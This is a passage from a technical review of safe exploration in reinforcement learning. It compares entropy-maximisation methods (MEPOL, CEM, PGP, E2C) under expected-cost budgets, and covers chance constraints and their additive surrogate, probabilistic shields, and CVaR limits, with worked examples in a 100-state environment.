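The agent first collects N states. For each sample i, the estimator finds the k-th nearest other sample and computes the volume Vᵢ of the ball that reaches it. About k of the N samples lie in this ball, so the density near sample i is roughly k/(N Vᵢ). The entropy estimate averages the negative logarithm of these densities and adds a correction:

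Ĥ = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[k/(N Vᵢ)] + ln k − ψ(k).

Here ψ is the digamma function. For k = 4, the correction is 0.13. Entropy over a continuous space can be negative, unlike entropy over a finite set of states, so an estimate of −2 is not an error.

To improve the policy, the algorithm must also estimate how entropy would change under slightly different action probabilities. Collecting new samples for each small change would be slow, so it reweights the old ones by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the actions that led to them. Mutti and colleagues prove that the reweighted estimate becomes unbiased as the number of samples grows, but its variance can be high if the new policy differs much from the old one. MEPOL therefore changes the policy only by a limited amount before collecting a new batch.

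The estimator pools the states from all the episodes in a batch without tracking which episode each came from. It therefore measures the entropy of the average occupancy, and hazards count in full even if the agent covers them only in rare episodes. Like a measured average cost, the estimate can also miss these hazards. If the agent spends one episode in 1,337 entirely among hazards, only about one ten-episode batch in 134 contains any hazardous states.

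The designer also chooses which features of the state count towards distance. Mutti and colleagues used 7 of the 29 dimensions for a simulated four-legged robot and 24 of the 47 for a humanoid, to obtain reliable behaviour that people could interpret visually. If the chosen features do not distinguish a hazard from its surroundings, visiting it adds little to the estimated entropy, so the agent has less incentive to spend its cost budget there.

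### Constrained entropy maximisation

Yang and Spaan combined this estimator with their budget d on average episode cost. Their algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), trains a neural-network policy. They concentrate on problems with few possible starting states, where the agent has to travel to achieve coverage. Each round of training, or epoch, proceeds as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes of length T and records the states, actions and costs.
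2. The algorithm updates a safety weight ω, which is the Lagrange multiplier, to max(0, ω + λ · (average episode cost − d)), where λ is a step size.
3. It adjusts the policy in small steps to increase the estimated entropy minus ω times an estimate of the cost.
4. It stops adjusting when the new policy's state distribution differs from the old one by more than a set amount, discards the batch and starts again.

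The fourth step limits the change to a trust region. CEM defines this region by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and estimates the divergence from the same neighbouring samples.

In the second step, training lowers ω while the average cost is below d. This reduces the penalty for visiting hazards until the entropy term makes them worth visiting again, so the agent spends its budget. In the environment with 100 states and a budget of 1, ω would have to settle at 0.024 per unit of cost, the value at which the best policy costs exactly 1 per episode. Until then, the agent can exceed the budget.

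CEM adjusts its safety weight using the undiscounted cost that the agent incurred, but it updates the policy using a discounted cost, because gradients of long undiscounted sums vary so much from batch to batch that they can make training unstable. Yang and Spaan argue that the two costs lead to the same solution with a rescaled weight if episodes are much longer than the period over which the discount factor takes effect.

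Yang and Spaan also give a convergence result showing that the weight ω ends up near its optimal value. The result assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current weight, but nothing guarantees this for a neural network. This assumption is probably why Wolf and colleagues describe CEM as heuristic and without a global convergence guarantee, even for small finite environments, while Yang and Spaan call it approximately convergent.

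Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, in each of which an unsafe interaction costs 1:

- BasicNav, a two-dimensional navigation task with a hazard in the centre
- MountainCar, where a car must not go too far to the left
- CartPole, where a cart balancing a pole must stay within a certain region
- PointGoal, where a simple robot with a 36-dimensional state must avoid several hazards and a vase
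- CarButton, where a car-like robot with a 56-dimensional state must avoid fixed and moving hazards and a wrong button

Each method was trained ten times with different random seeds. One of the three baselines was MEPOL, which has no safety constraint. The other two were constrained versions of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness in the choice of actions. One received only this reward, and the other also received a bonus for states far from their neighbours.

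MEPOL achieved high coverage in all five environments but broke the safety limit, and maps of the states it visited in the three simpler environments showed that it covered the unsafe areas too. Both versions of soft actor-critic learned safe policies but improved coverage considerably only in MountainCar and CartPole. This suggests that choosing actions at random is not a reliable way to cover states. Only CEM achieved high coverage while keeping costs within the limit.

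Yang and Spaan then used the trained policies to guide agents learning a specific task in PointGoal and CarButton. An agent guided by MEPOL earned high rewards quickly but was hardly safer than one that learned from scratch. A guide trained with constrained soft actor-critic kept its agent safe, but the agent earned lower rewards than an agent without a guide. With CEM as the guide, agents learned quickly and stayed within the limit. The comparison with MEPOL is not entirely even, because for MEPOL they switched off the mechanism that lets the guide take over in dangerous situations. An unsafe guide could not perform that role.

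All these safety results concern average episode cost. Yang and Spaan's graphs show the average cost in each epoch, with the standard deviation across the ten training runs. This standard deviation measures how much the runs' averages differed, not how much cost varied between the episodes of one trained agent. If all ten runs had learned the concentrated policy, their averages would have agreed closely, and the graphs would have looked the same as for ten spread policies.

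### A penalty method with a guarantee for the final policy

Methods that adjust a multiplier tend to overshoot in both directions, so the final policy's cost may be above or below the limit. Guarantees for these methods often apply only to the average over all training rounds, where slack in some rounds can offset violations in others. A designer also cannot use an average of many neural networks. Wolf and colleagues therefore developed the Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP), which has a guarantee for the last policy it produces.

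PGP uses a squared penalty instead of a multiplier. It maximises entropy minus β times the square of the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit, with no penalty for policies within the limit. The entropy is measured over the discounted occupancy of state-action pairs, so it rewards variety in actions as well as states. Each round, the algorithm estimates the occupancy from a batch of episodes, then calculates how much slightly more time in each pair would change the penalised objective. These values serve as the rewards for an ordinary policy-gradient update. Rarely visited pairs receive high rewards, and costly pairs receive a deduction proportional to the current excess.

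Under a squared penalty, the optimum lies above the limit because the penalty has zero slope at the limit, while entropy is still rising with the hazard share. In the 100-state environment with the hazard share capped at 0.01, the optimal share is about 0.0111 when β = 1,000, so the average cost is 1.11 against a budget of 1. When β = 100, the optimal share is 0.0188, nearly twice the cap. Larger values of β reduce the excess but slow training.

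The theorem states that, for any accuracy ε, PGP can produce a final policy whose expected entropy is within ε of the constrained optimum and whose expected excess over the limit is at most ε. It covers finite environments and policies that satisfy certain regularity conditions. The number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes. Wolf and colleagues expect that better techniques can reduce this number, and their experiments suggest that the theoretical batch sizes are larger than necessary.

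The budget limits a policy's average cost over episodes. The theorem guarantees that the amount by which this cost exceeds the budget, averaged over the possible outcomes of training, is at most ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that training produces a policy exceeding the budget by 10ε or more is at most 10%. The theorem does not bound the cost of the worst episodes of a policy that meets the budget.

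The theorem also assumes that the limit has a finite Lagrange multiplier. Wolf and colleagues write that for linear constraints, such as cost budgets, it is enough that some policy meets the limit. A budget of exactly zero in the environment with 100 states is an exception. Many policies meet it by staying in the safe states, but as shown above, no finite penalty makes complete avoidance optimal, so the multiplier does not exist. With smoothed entropy, a finite penalty would be enough, but their result for the smoothed version still relies on a multiplier for the original problem. The guarantee therefore suits small positive budgets, and a designer who wants no hazardous visits at all needs a different kind of constraint.

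Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with a tuned multiplier-based method by Ying and colleagues (2025), first in FrozenLake, a small grid world, with ten training runs per method. PGP met the safety limit with an entropy slightly below that of an unconstrained agent, while the other method's policies oscillated around the limit. In the last 1,000 epochs, 92% of PGP's policies were below the limit or within 0.01 of it, compared with 51% for the other method. Entropy hardly depended on β once β was large enough to enforce the limit, but training took longer as β increased, from about 2,200 epochs at β = 0.005 to 10,000 at β = 100.

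The second comparison used SafeCartpole, in which a moving cart must swing a hanging pole upright without going too far to either side. The theorem doesn't cover this continuous environment. Each method had five training runs. In the last 500 epochs, 94% of PGP's policies met the same tolerance, against 53% of the other method's. The pole stayed up for more than 60 steps under 86% of PGP's policies, against 42% of the other method's. These are percentages of saved policies, each judged by its average cost, not of safe episodes.

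In SafeCartpole, the measured cost moved towards the limit as entropy rose during training, because swinging the pole up requires the cart to travel. This agrees with the calculation for the environment with 100 states. However, with the largest penalty tested, the trained policies still ended on average 13.7 units below the limit, with a standard deviation of 8.1. PGP does not penalise policies within the limit, so the penalty itself does not explain this slack. Noisy cost estimates may be responsible, since an overestimate can trigger the penalty before the true cost reaches the limit. The best policy may also not need the whole budget.

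### Exploration bonuses for teams

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) combines coverage with a task for several agents. Its method, E2C, rewards agents for unfamiliar observations while limiting the expected discounted cost, either for each agent separately or for the whole team. In tasks where groups of simulated rovers must meet at points of interest without colliding, E2C earned about as much reward as an unconstrained method and incurred roughly half the cost. A single limit for the team worked better than individual limits when there were more rovers.

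In their comparisons, constrained agents without this kind of bonus learned early in training to stand still in some tasks, which avoids collisions but fails the task. Rewarding random actions did not solve the problem, and under a tight limit it gave the worst results, because the agents kept exceeding the limit and their multipliers kept growing.

In the rover tasks, the bonus for an observation is one divided by the number of times the agent has made that observation in the current episode. The count resets each episode, so hazards and safe places seen in earlier episodes both earn the full bonus again. Apart from a weighting for points of interest, this bonus has a fixed maximum, unlike the marginal entropy of the average occupancy, so a large enough multiplier on the cost can outweigh it. But the limit still applies to average cost, so it allows rare episodes with many collisions.

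## Chance constraints on how often an episode goes wrong

An expected-cost budget limits the average harm an agent does, and a coverage-seeking agent has a reason to use the whole budget. A chance constraint limits the share of episodes in which the agent does any harm. For example, a designer might let the agent enter the hazard set in at most one episode in ten, however long it then stays there.

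### Limits on a step and on an episode

A joint chance constraint requires that the probability of the agent taking at least one hazardous step during the episode not exceed δ. A per-step chance constraint requires that, at every step t, the probability of the agent being in the hazard set not exceed δ.

In the environment with 100 states, the spread and concentrated policies both have a probability of exactly 0.1 of being in a hazard at any step. A per-step limit of 0.1 therefore allows both, but a joint limit of 0.1 allows only the concentrated policy, because the spread policy takes hazardous steps in every episode. A policy that picks each state at random also meets the per-step limit, although only about one in 38,000 of its episodes is free of hazards (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027).

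The two limits are equivalent for irreversible hazards. An agent that has fallen into a trap is still there at the last step, so the probability of being in a trap at step 100 equals the probability of ever having entered one. The early-entry policy, which enters a trap at the first step in a tenth of episodes, meets both limits when they are set at 0.1. The trap policy, which enters one at step 91 of every episode, fails both. The limits differ only for hazards the agent can leave, where a per-step limit can allow a separate chance of a breach at each step of a 100-step episode.

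### The union bound

Let N be the number of hazardous steps in an episode. If the agent enters the hazard set at all, N is at least 1, so a variable that equals 1 in episodes with a breach and 0 in the others can never exceed N. Taking averages gives the union bound:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = Σₜ P(sₜ is hazardous).

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected cost, with a cost of 1 for each hazardous step. Requiring E[N] ≤ δ therefore guarantees that the joint constraint holds. Wachi and colleagues trace this additive surrogate for the joint constraint to 2015 work by Ono and colleagues.

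How loose the bound is depends on how long breaches last, because

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The bound overestimates the risk by a factor equal to the average number of hazardous steps in episodes that have any. It is exact if each of those episodes has only one hazardous step. For the concentrated policy it is 100 times too high, since E[N] is 10 and the true probability is 0.1.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, use the additive form because standard learning algorithms can optimise it. They require the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the n steps of an episode, to be at least 1 − δ/n. This is equivalent to requiring the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], to be at most δ. They prove that every policy meeting this condition keeps the whole episode safe with probability at least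 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the average probability of being in a safe state must be at least 0.999.

Their theorem also shows that such a policy exists if some policy keeps whole episodes safe with probability at least 1 − δ/n. This condition can be hard to meet. Suppose gusts of wind blow a robot into the hazard set in 1% of episodes, whatever it does, and it takes 20 steps to get out each time. Then E[N] is at least 0.2, so no policy meets the surrogate at δ = 0.1, although a careful robot easily meets the joint constraint.

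For tasks without a fixed end, Paternain and colleagues discount later steps, and the guarantee holds only up to a time K that the designer chooses. The expected discounted number of hazardous steps must be at most γᴷδ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.037 for a guarantee over 100 steps and 0.00066 over 500 steps.

### What the surrogate costs in coverage

Under a joint limit δ, an agent in the environment with 100 states can spend a fraction δ of its time in hazards by staying in them throughout a fraction δ of its episodes. Under the surrogate, it can spend only δ/100 of its time in hazards.

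| δ | Highest entropy under the joint constraint | Highest entropy under the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.605 | 4.506 |
| 0.01 | 4.534 | 4.501 |
| 0.001 | 4.506 | 4.500 |

At δ = 0.1, the joint constraint does not reduce entropy, because the concentrated policy satisfies it. The surrogate limits the agent to an average of 0.1 hazardous steps per episode, which removes nearly everything it could gain from hazards.

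Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general bound on this loss. If λ is the surrogate's Lagrange multiplier, the best value under the joint constraint exceeds the best value under the surrogate by at most

λδ(n − 1)/n.

They prove it for a sum of rewards, assuming that the agent's policy class can represent any policy. They compare the surrogate with a looser limit on the average number of hazardous steps. The same argument works for state entropy because the highest attainable entropy is a concave function of that limit. At δ = 0.1, λ is 4.71, the marginal entropy at a hazard share of 0.001, so the bound on the loss is 0.47 nats. The actual loss is about 0.10 nats.

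Chen and colleagues point out that the two constraints coincide at δ = 0 but that λ depends on δ. For a coverage-seeking agent, λ grows only logarithmically as δ falls, so the bound still shrinks to zero.

The surrogate reduces coverage where hazardous states make up much of what there is to cover, but hardly at all where the agent only passes through them to reach safe states. In the building with 50 safe states on the agent's side of a hazardous doorway and 49 on the other, for example, the joint constraint with δ = 0.1 lets the agent cross in one episode out of ten. The surrogate allows the same, because a crossing takes a single hazardous step. If the agent crosses at once in those episodes and stays on the far side, its entropy is about 4.235 nats under either limit, compared with 3.912 if it never crosses.

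### One bit of memory

A designer with a complete model of a finite environment can constrain P(N ≥ 1) directly, without the surrogate, by adding one bit of memory to the state. The bit is 0 at the start of each episode and changes to 1 once the agent has taken a hazardous step. The cost is 1 for a hazardous step taken while the bit is 0, and 0 for every other step. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent entered the hazard set and 0 if it did not, so its average is exactly P(N ≥ 1).

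The joint chance constraint has thus become an expected-cost budget of δ in an environment with twice as many states, 200 in the running example. The planner can use the occupancy programme for constrained decision processes, with unknowns qₜ(s, m, a), where m is the bit. The budget reads

Σₜ Σ q ₜ(s, 0, a) ≤ δ,

where the inner sum runs over hazardous states s and all actions a. To find the state entropy, the planner first adds up the occupancies for both values of m, so that a state counts once whatever the bit. The problem is still convex.

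A limit on the probability of exceeding a cost level works the same way, but needs a counter instead of a bit. For P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05, with a cost of 1 per hazardous step, the counter takes seven values (0 to 5, and "more than 5").

Wachi and colleagues nevertheless call joint chance constraints "quite challenging" to solve directly, and they report that most earlier work relies on approximations or special assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. The exact solution applies only when the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to enumerate. A walking robot has continuous joint angles, and its designer rarely knows exactly how it will respond to the floor. It has to learn from sampled episodes, usually with a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex in the network's parameters.

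### Learning from sampled episodes

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by estimating how its objective and constraints would change if its parameters changed slightly. Textbook formulas do this for sums of rewards or costs. The probability of staying safe for a whole episode is not such a sum, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why most researchers constrained cumulative costs instead. Earlier work by the same group supplied an explicit formula:

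∇P(safe) = E[I · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where I is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that follows this gradient makes the actions it took in safe episodes more likely. Chen and colleagues also developed a version with lower variance.

The formula is correct but provides little information about individual actions. The algorithm gets one yes-or-no result per episode, and every action in a safe episode receives the same credit, even those that nearly caused an accident. The memory bit can help because it assigns the breach to the step where it happened, so ordinary methods can learn which situations tend to precede a breach. Breaches remain just as rare in the data, so a small δ still requires many episodes.

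Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this difficulty on robots. At each update, their algorithm looks for a change that satisfies a condition designed to keep the policy within its safety limit and is as close as possible to the change that would most improve the task objective. Their theory covers exact joint chance constraints, but in the experiments they found that the exact version "tends to stall learning", possibly because its signal is so sparse, and they used the additive surrogate instead. They also smoothed the cost to give the robot an incentive to stay away from the edge of the safe set.

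They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with δ = 0.1 and episodes of 10 seconds, or 500 decisions. The surrogate thus aims at no more than one unsafe decision in 5,000. A Crazyflie drone had δ = 0.05 and 1,000 decisions per episode, which gives one in 20,000. The safety measure in the results was the one that a joint constraint limits, the share of episodes with at least one violation:

- When the humanoid learned to walk, it had far fewer episodes with violations than under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm without a constraint, and eventually earned comparable rewards.
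- In a squatting task, where its base had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground, the new method was safer than two established methods that limit expected cost. It also earned more than one of them and about as much as the other.
- The drone had to reach changing targets among moving obstacles. It matched PPO's task performance closely with a low violation rate, whereas PPO gave up safety for higher returns, even with penalties for approaching obstacles.

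PPO with a safety penalty did about as well in the squatting task when the penalty had the right weight, but Mestres and colleagues found no way to choose that weight in advance. The trained policies also worked on the physical robots without further training.

These results carry no formal guarantee of 90% or 95% safety, because the surrogate gives an exact guarantee only for undiscounted costs and the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. Mestres and colleagues prove that discounting multiplies the guaranteed upper bound on the breach probability by a factor that grows with episode length. For 500 steps the factor is about 30, so a limit of 0.1 becomes a bound of about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed, and show how to restore the exact limit by tightening the constraint.

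### After the first breach

A joint chance constraint counts an episode as unsafe as soon as the agent enters the hazard set, and nothing the agent does later in that episode can raise the count. This may not matter much for an agent pursuing an ordinary reward, since it might return to its task. But a coverage-seeking agent has an incentive to keep exploring the hazardous states because it has visited them less than the others.

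In the environment with 100 states, this incentive fully determines the optimal policy. A joint limit of 0.05 allows at most one episode in twenty to contain hazards, so the hazard share cannot exceed 0.05, and it reaches 0.05 only if every step of those episodes is hazardous. Entropy rises with the hazard share up to 0.1, so every optimal policy spends those episodes entirely among the hazards, at a cost of 100 each.

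An expected-cost budget of 5 gives the same maximum entropy, 4.588 nats, and the same average cost, but it leaves the agent indifferent between five hazardous steps in every episode and 100 in one episode out of twenty. The chance constraint rules out the first pattern and leaves only the second, which is the most concentrated. For any δ up to 0.1, replacing an expected-cost budget of 100δ with a joint chance constraint of δ turns the worst permitted distribution of episode costs into the required one.

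A limit on how often the cost exceeds a given level has the same problem above that level. Suppose that P(C > 5) must be at most 0.05. Under this limit, the agent gets the most coverage by taking five hazardous steps in 95% of its episodes and 100 in the other 5%, for an average cost of 9.75. Its entropy is then within 0.0001 nats of the maximum.

The looseness of the additive surrogate partly protects against long breaches, because the surrogate counts every hazardous step towards the limit. At δ = 0.1, it allows an episode with 100 hazardous steps at most once in 1,000 episodes, whereas the joint constraint allows one in every ten. A designer who replaces the surrogate with the exact constraint to gain coverage therefore loses a limit on the length of breaches that may have been worth keeping.

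A chance constraint also does not account for the severity of a breach, so a scratch and the loss of the robot count the same if both involve entering the hazard set. Paternain and colleagues allow a separate limit for each of several safe sets, so a designer can give the worst hazards the smallest δ. This helps if the designer can group the hazards by severity, but it does not limit the damage within a group.

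A chance constraint suits traps, where all the harm comes from entering, because it limits how often the agent enters. An expected budget of one hazardous step per episode allows the agent to end every episode in a trap. A joint limit of 0.01 gives the same maximum entropy, but to reach it the agent must enter a trap at the first step of one episode in a hundred. It then loses the robot in 1% of episodes, whereas under the expected budget it could lose the robot in all of them.

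### Risk over many episodes

Each new episode brings a new risk of a breach. If episodes are independent and each has a breach with probability δ, the probability of at least one breach in K episodes is

1 − (1 − δ)ᴷ.

An agent that uses the whole limit of δ = 0.01 has a 63% chance of at least one breach over 100 independent episodes, and a more than 99.99% chance over 1,000. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any breach in 100 episodes needs a limit of about 0.0001 per episode. A robot that falls into a trap on a real site cannot start another episode, so if it uses the whole 1% limit, it lasts about 100 episodes on average.

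Even if episodes are not independent, the union bound limits the probability of at least one breach to Kδ. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a map contains an error that leads the robot into a hazard in every episode. The probability of any breach in 100 episodes is then only 1%, but if the map has the error, all 100 episodes contain a breach. The expected number of breaches is 1, the same as for 100 independent episodes that each have a 1% chance of a breach. Which case is worse depends on whether the owner can stop after the first accident and correct the map.

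### A required probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel limit the probability of getting stuck instead of the probability of touching a hazard. Their δ is the required probability of safety, so a higher δ is stricter. For example, δ = 0.98 accepts a 2% risk of failure.

Their agent starts in a home state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. It receives an exploration bonus for actions whose effects it does not yet know well. At a random moment, someone recalls it. The agent must explore so that, after the recall, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

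The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate this with two equally likely environments, one where the way home is up and one where it is to the left. A way home exists in both, but an agent that cannot tell them apart does not know which way to go.

Averaging the possible environments into one would also give the wrong answer. Suppose a door on the way home is permanently locked with probability one half. In the averaged model, each attempt to open it succeeds with probability one half, so an agent that keeps trying almost certainly gets home, whereas in reality it stays outside in half of the cases.

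The timing of the recall also affects what the constraint measures. If the recall comes at step 100 of the running example with traps, the trap policy can never return, while the early-entry policy can return in 90% of episodes. If it comes at a uniformly random step, both can return with probability 0.9, because the trap policy is free for the first 90 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel use an exponentially distributed recall time, which works like discounting and gives late accidents even less weight. Their method also allows a fixed recall time, which avoids this problem.

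They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets the constraint. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, finding truth values that satisfy a list of conditions, into an exploration problem. Each possible environment corresponds to one assignment of truth values, and a return path exists only if that assignment satisfies every condition. The difficulty comes from correlated uncertainty about the environment, so the result does not conflict with the memory-bit method, which assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities.

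To get a problem that a computer can solve, they replace the belief with its average environment and subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. The resulting estimate is never higher than the true probability of return, so a policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original one. For a move that either always succeeds or always fails, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), where p is its probability of success. They found this penalty to be about twice as large as necessary, which makes the agent more cautious than δ requires.

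The algorithm then finds the return policy with the highest corrected probability of reaching home, counting only the first arrival, much as the memory bit counts only the first hazardous step. Next, it solves a constrained decision process for the exploration. The solution often randomises between actions, which led the agent on inefficient random walks, so the algorithm takes the safest of the proposed actions. After every move, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

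Their first experiments used grid worlds in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent sees the heights of neighbouring squares and can descend any cliff, but it can climb only one level at a time. In randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint explored a larger share of the squares than unconstrained agents, which tended to climb down into places they could not leave.

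They then simulated a Mars rover on real terrain data covering 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps. This entropy measures uncertainty about the terrain, not how evenly the rover spread its visits.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in map entropy |
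|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with the constraint applied to the averaged environment did just as badly, even at a level of 0.98. Safe exploration was not possible at a level of 1.0. Planning took about 5.9 seconds per step at 0.98 and 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

The experiment shows that a safety constraint can improve coverage when mistakes end exploration. This depends on mistakes having lasting effects, which they don't for the trap policy because its simulator resets after each episode.

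The required level applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. A rover that has survived so far plans again with the same δ, so the accepted risks can add up over a long mission, as they do over repeated episodes. An exploration bonus disappears once the agent knows the terrain, but an entropy maximiser still has a reason to take risks up to its limit in every episode.

### Shields with a risk limit

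A designer can also enforce a chance constraint from outside the agent with a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the environment and replaces it if it is too dangerous. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines shields that must keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a threshold.

For a threshold of zero, a shield can make every policy safe without changing any policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for thresholds strictly between zero and one, no shield can do both in every environment. Suppose a robot enters a left or right room with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and an action that always causes disaster. If the threshold is 0.5, a policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is safe, whichever room it is, but a policy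 that takes it in both rooms causes disaster every time.

The probability of failure depends on all the episodes that might have happened, but a shield observes only one. When the robot proposes the dangerous action in the left room, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in the right one. Blocking the action interferes with a policy that met the limit, but allowing it in both rooms lets through a policy that always fails.

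Shields must therefore make an assumption about the other branches. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, so it never blocks a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour, so it guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

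Heck and colleagues mainly propose building a shield from the agent's own behaviour. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds actions the agent has proposed, each together with the history that led to it, as long as the worst policy the shield would allow still meets the threshold. In the two-room example, allowing the dangerous action in the first room where the robot proposes it uses up all the permitted risk. The shield can grow between episodes while the agent is running, but growing it within an episode could break the guarantee.

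They compared this method with a widely used probabilistic shield that blocks any action raising the risk by more than a set amount. In a power-management task with a reward-seeking agent, the older shield blocked nothing, and the failure probability stayed at 47.9% even with a threshold of 1%. The new shield, updated between episodes, kept the failure probability at about 4.7% with a threshold of 5%. It allowed 84% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a shield that permits no avoidable risk. In a drone-delivery task with a threshold of 20%, a version of the new shield built from recorded behaviour allowed 66% of choices, compared with 21%.

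The gain was much smaller for agents that chose their actions at random. In the same drone task, the shields built from histories allowed 72% of a random agent's choices, the same as the shield that permits no avoidable risk. A version that ignored history allowed up to 81%. A likely reason is that a random agent rarely repeats a history, so permission for one history seldom applies later. A coverage-seeking agent that varies its routes could have the same problem.

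All these guarantees require a complete and correct model of the environment. Given such a model, a designer who controls the agent's training can also use the memory bit to find the best policy directly. A shield is useful when the agent already exists or keeps changing, but it limits only the probability of reaching a bad state, not the damage that follows.

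## CVaR constraints on the average of the worst episodes

A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes. It therefore depends on both how often episodes go wrong and how badly, whereas a chance constraint limits only how often.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that at most a share α of episodes exceeds:

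VaR(C) = min { z : P(C > z) ≤ α }.

VaR is at or below m exactly when P(C > m) ≤ α. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats a VaR constraint and a chance constraint as the same thing. The paper describes VaR as useful when there is a clear failure state, but points out that VaR does not measure the costs that exceed it. The concentrated policy, which costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others, has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.1, because no more than a tenth of its episodes cost more than 0.

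CVaR is the average cost of the worst α share of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who developed its use in optimisation, showed that it equals

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

Here ν is a trial threshold, and max(C − ν, 0) is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds it, or zero if the cost is lower. The expectation averages this excess over all episodes. If exactly a share α of episodes have costs above ν, dividing by α gives the average excess over these worst episodes, and adding ν gives their average cost.

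Raising ν by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and removes P(C > ν)/α times as much from the second. This lowers the total as long as the cost exceeds ν in more than a fraction α of episodes, so the threshold ν that minimises the total is the VaR.

Papers on reinforcement learning often define CVaR as the average cost of the episodes that cost at least the VaR. This common definition agrees with the minimisation formula when the cost distribution is continuous, but the two can differ when costs are whole numbers. The concentrated policy's VaR is 0 and all its episodes cost at least 0, so the common definition gives the average over all episodes, which is 10. The minimisation formula gives 100, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Some papers label the level by the share of episodes outside the tail, so a level of 0.9 in Chow and colleagues' notation is α = 0.1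 here.

### Bounds on the average and the tail

For costs that are never negative,

E[C] ≤ CVaR(C) ≤ E[C]/α.

The left side holds because the worst episodes cost at least as much as the average episode. For the right side, setting ν = 0 in the formula gives E[C]/α, and the minimum cannot be higher than this. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also proves the upper bound and shows that a policy reaches it by spreading its entire cost equally over a share α of episodes. The concentrated policy does this at α = 0.1. An expected-cost budget of 10 therefore guarantees only that the worst tenth of episodes costs at most 100 on average. To guarantee a limit of 10 for those episodes through the expected-cost constraint alone, a designer would need a budget of 1.

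A CVaR limit d also bounds the probability of any cost M above d. Let p = P(C ≥ M). If p were α or more, the worst α share would consist entirely of episodes costing at least M, and CVaR would be above d. So p is below α, and the worst α share contains all the episodes that cost M or more. They contribute at least pM/α to its average, so pM/α ≤ d, or

P(C ≥ M) ≤ αd/M.

This is Markov's inequality with an extra factor of α. With α = 0.1 and a limit of 10, at most 5% of episodes can cost 20 or more, and at most 1% can cost 100 or more. With an expected-cost budget of 10, those fractions can be as high as 50% and 10%. The bound can't be tightened in general, because a policy that costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 10.

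### Equal costs in every episode

In the environment with 100 states, the concentrated policy has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1 and violates a limit of 10, while the spread policy satisfies the limit because its cost is 10 in every episode. The policy that draws its next state at random at every step also violates the limit, because its cost averages 10 over all episodes but about 15.5 over the worst tenth.

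The agent loses no coverage under this limit, because the spread policy has the maximum entropy of 4.605 nats. But the agent has very little choice of policy, because uniform occupancy requires an average cost of 10 and CVaR equals the average only if the cost never varies. Every optimal policy therefore takes exactly ten hazardous steps in every episode. The joint chance constraint instead made the agent put all its hazardous steps into a few episodes. At a looser CVaR limit of 25, the agent can still cover states uniformly when just under 2% of episodes consist entirely of hazardous steps.

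Equal costs become a problem when the hazards are traps. The trap policy, which enters a trap at step 91 of every episode, also has a CVaR of 10, which meets the limit. The early-entry policy, which enters a trap at the first step in a tenth of its episodes, has a CVaR of 100. The limit therefore rules out a policy that loses the robot in 10% of episodes but allows one that loses it in every episode. To achieve uniform occupancy under this limit, an agent has to enter a trap at step 91 of every episode. Under a limit of 1, it has to enter one at the last step of every episode to reach the highest entropy.

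The result changes if entering a trap costs 1 and ends the episode. C is then 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at most α, the worst α share contains all the bad episodes and its average is p/α. If p is larger, every episode in that share is bad. Hence

CVaR(C) = min(1, p/α).

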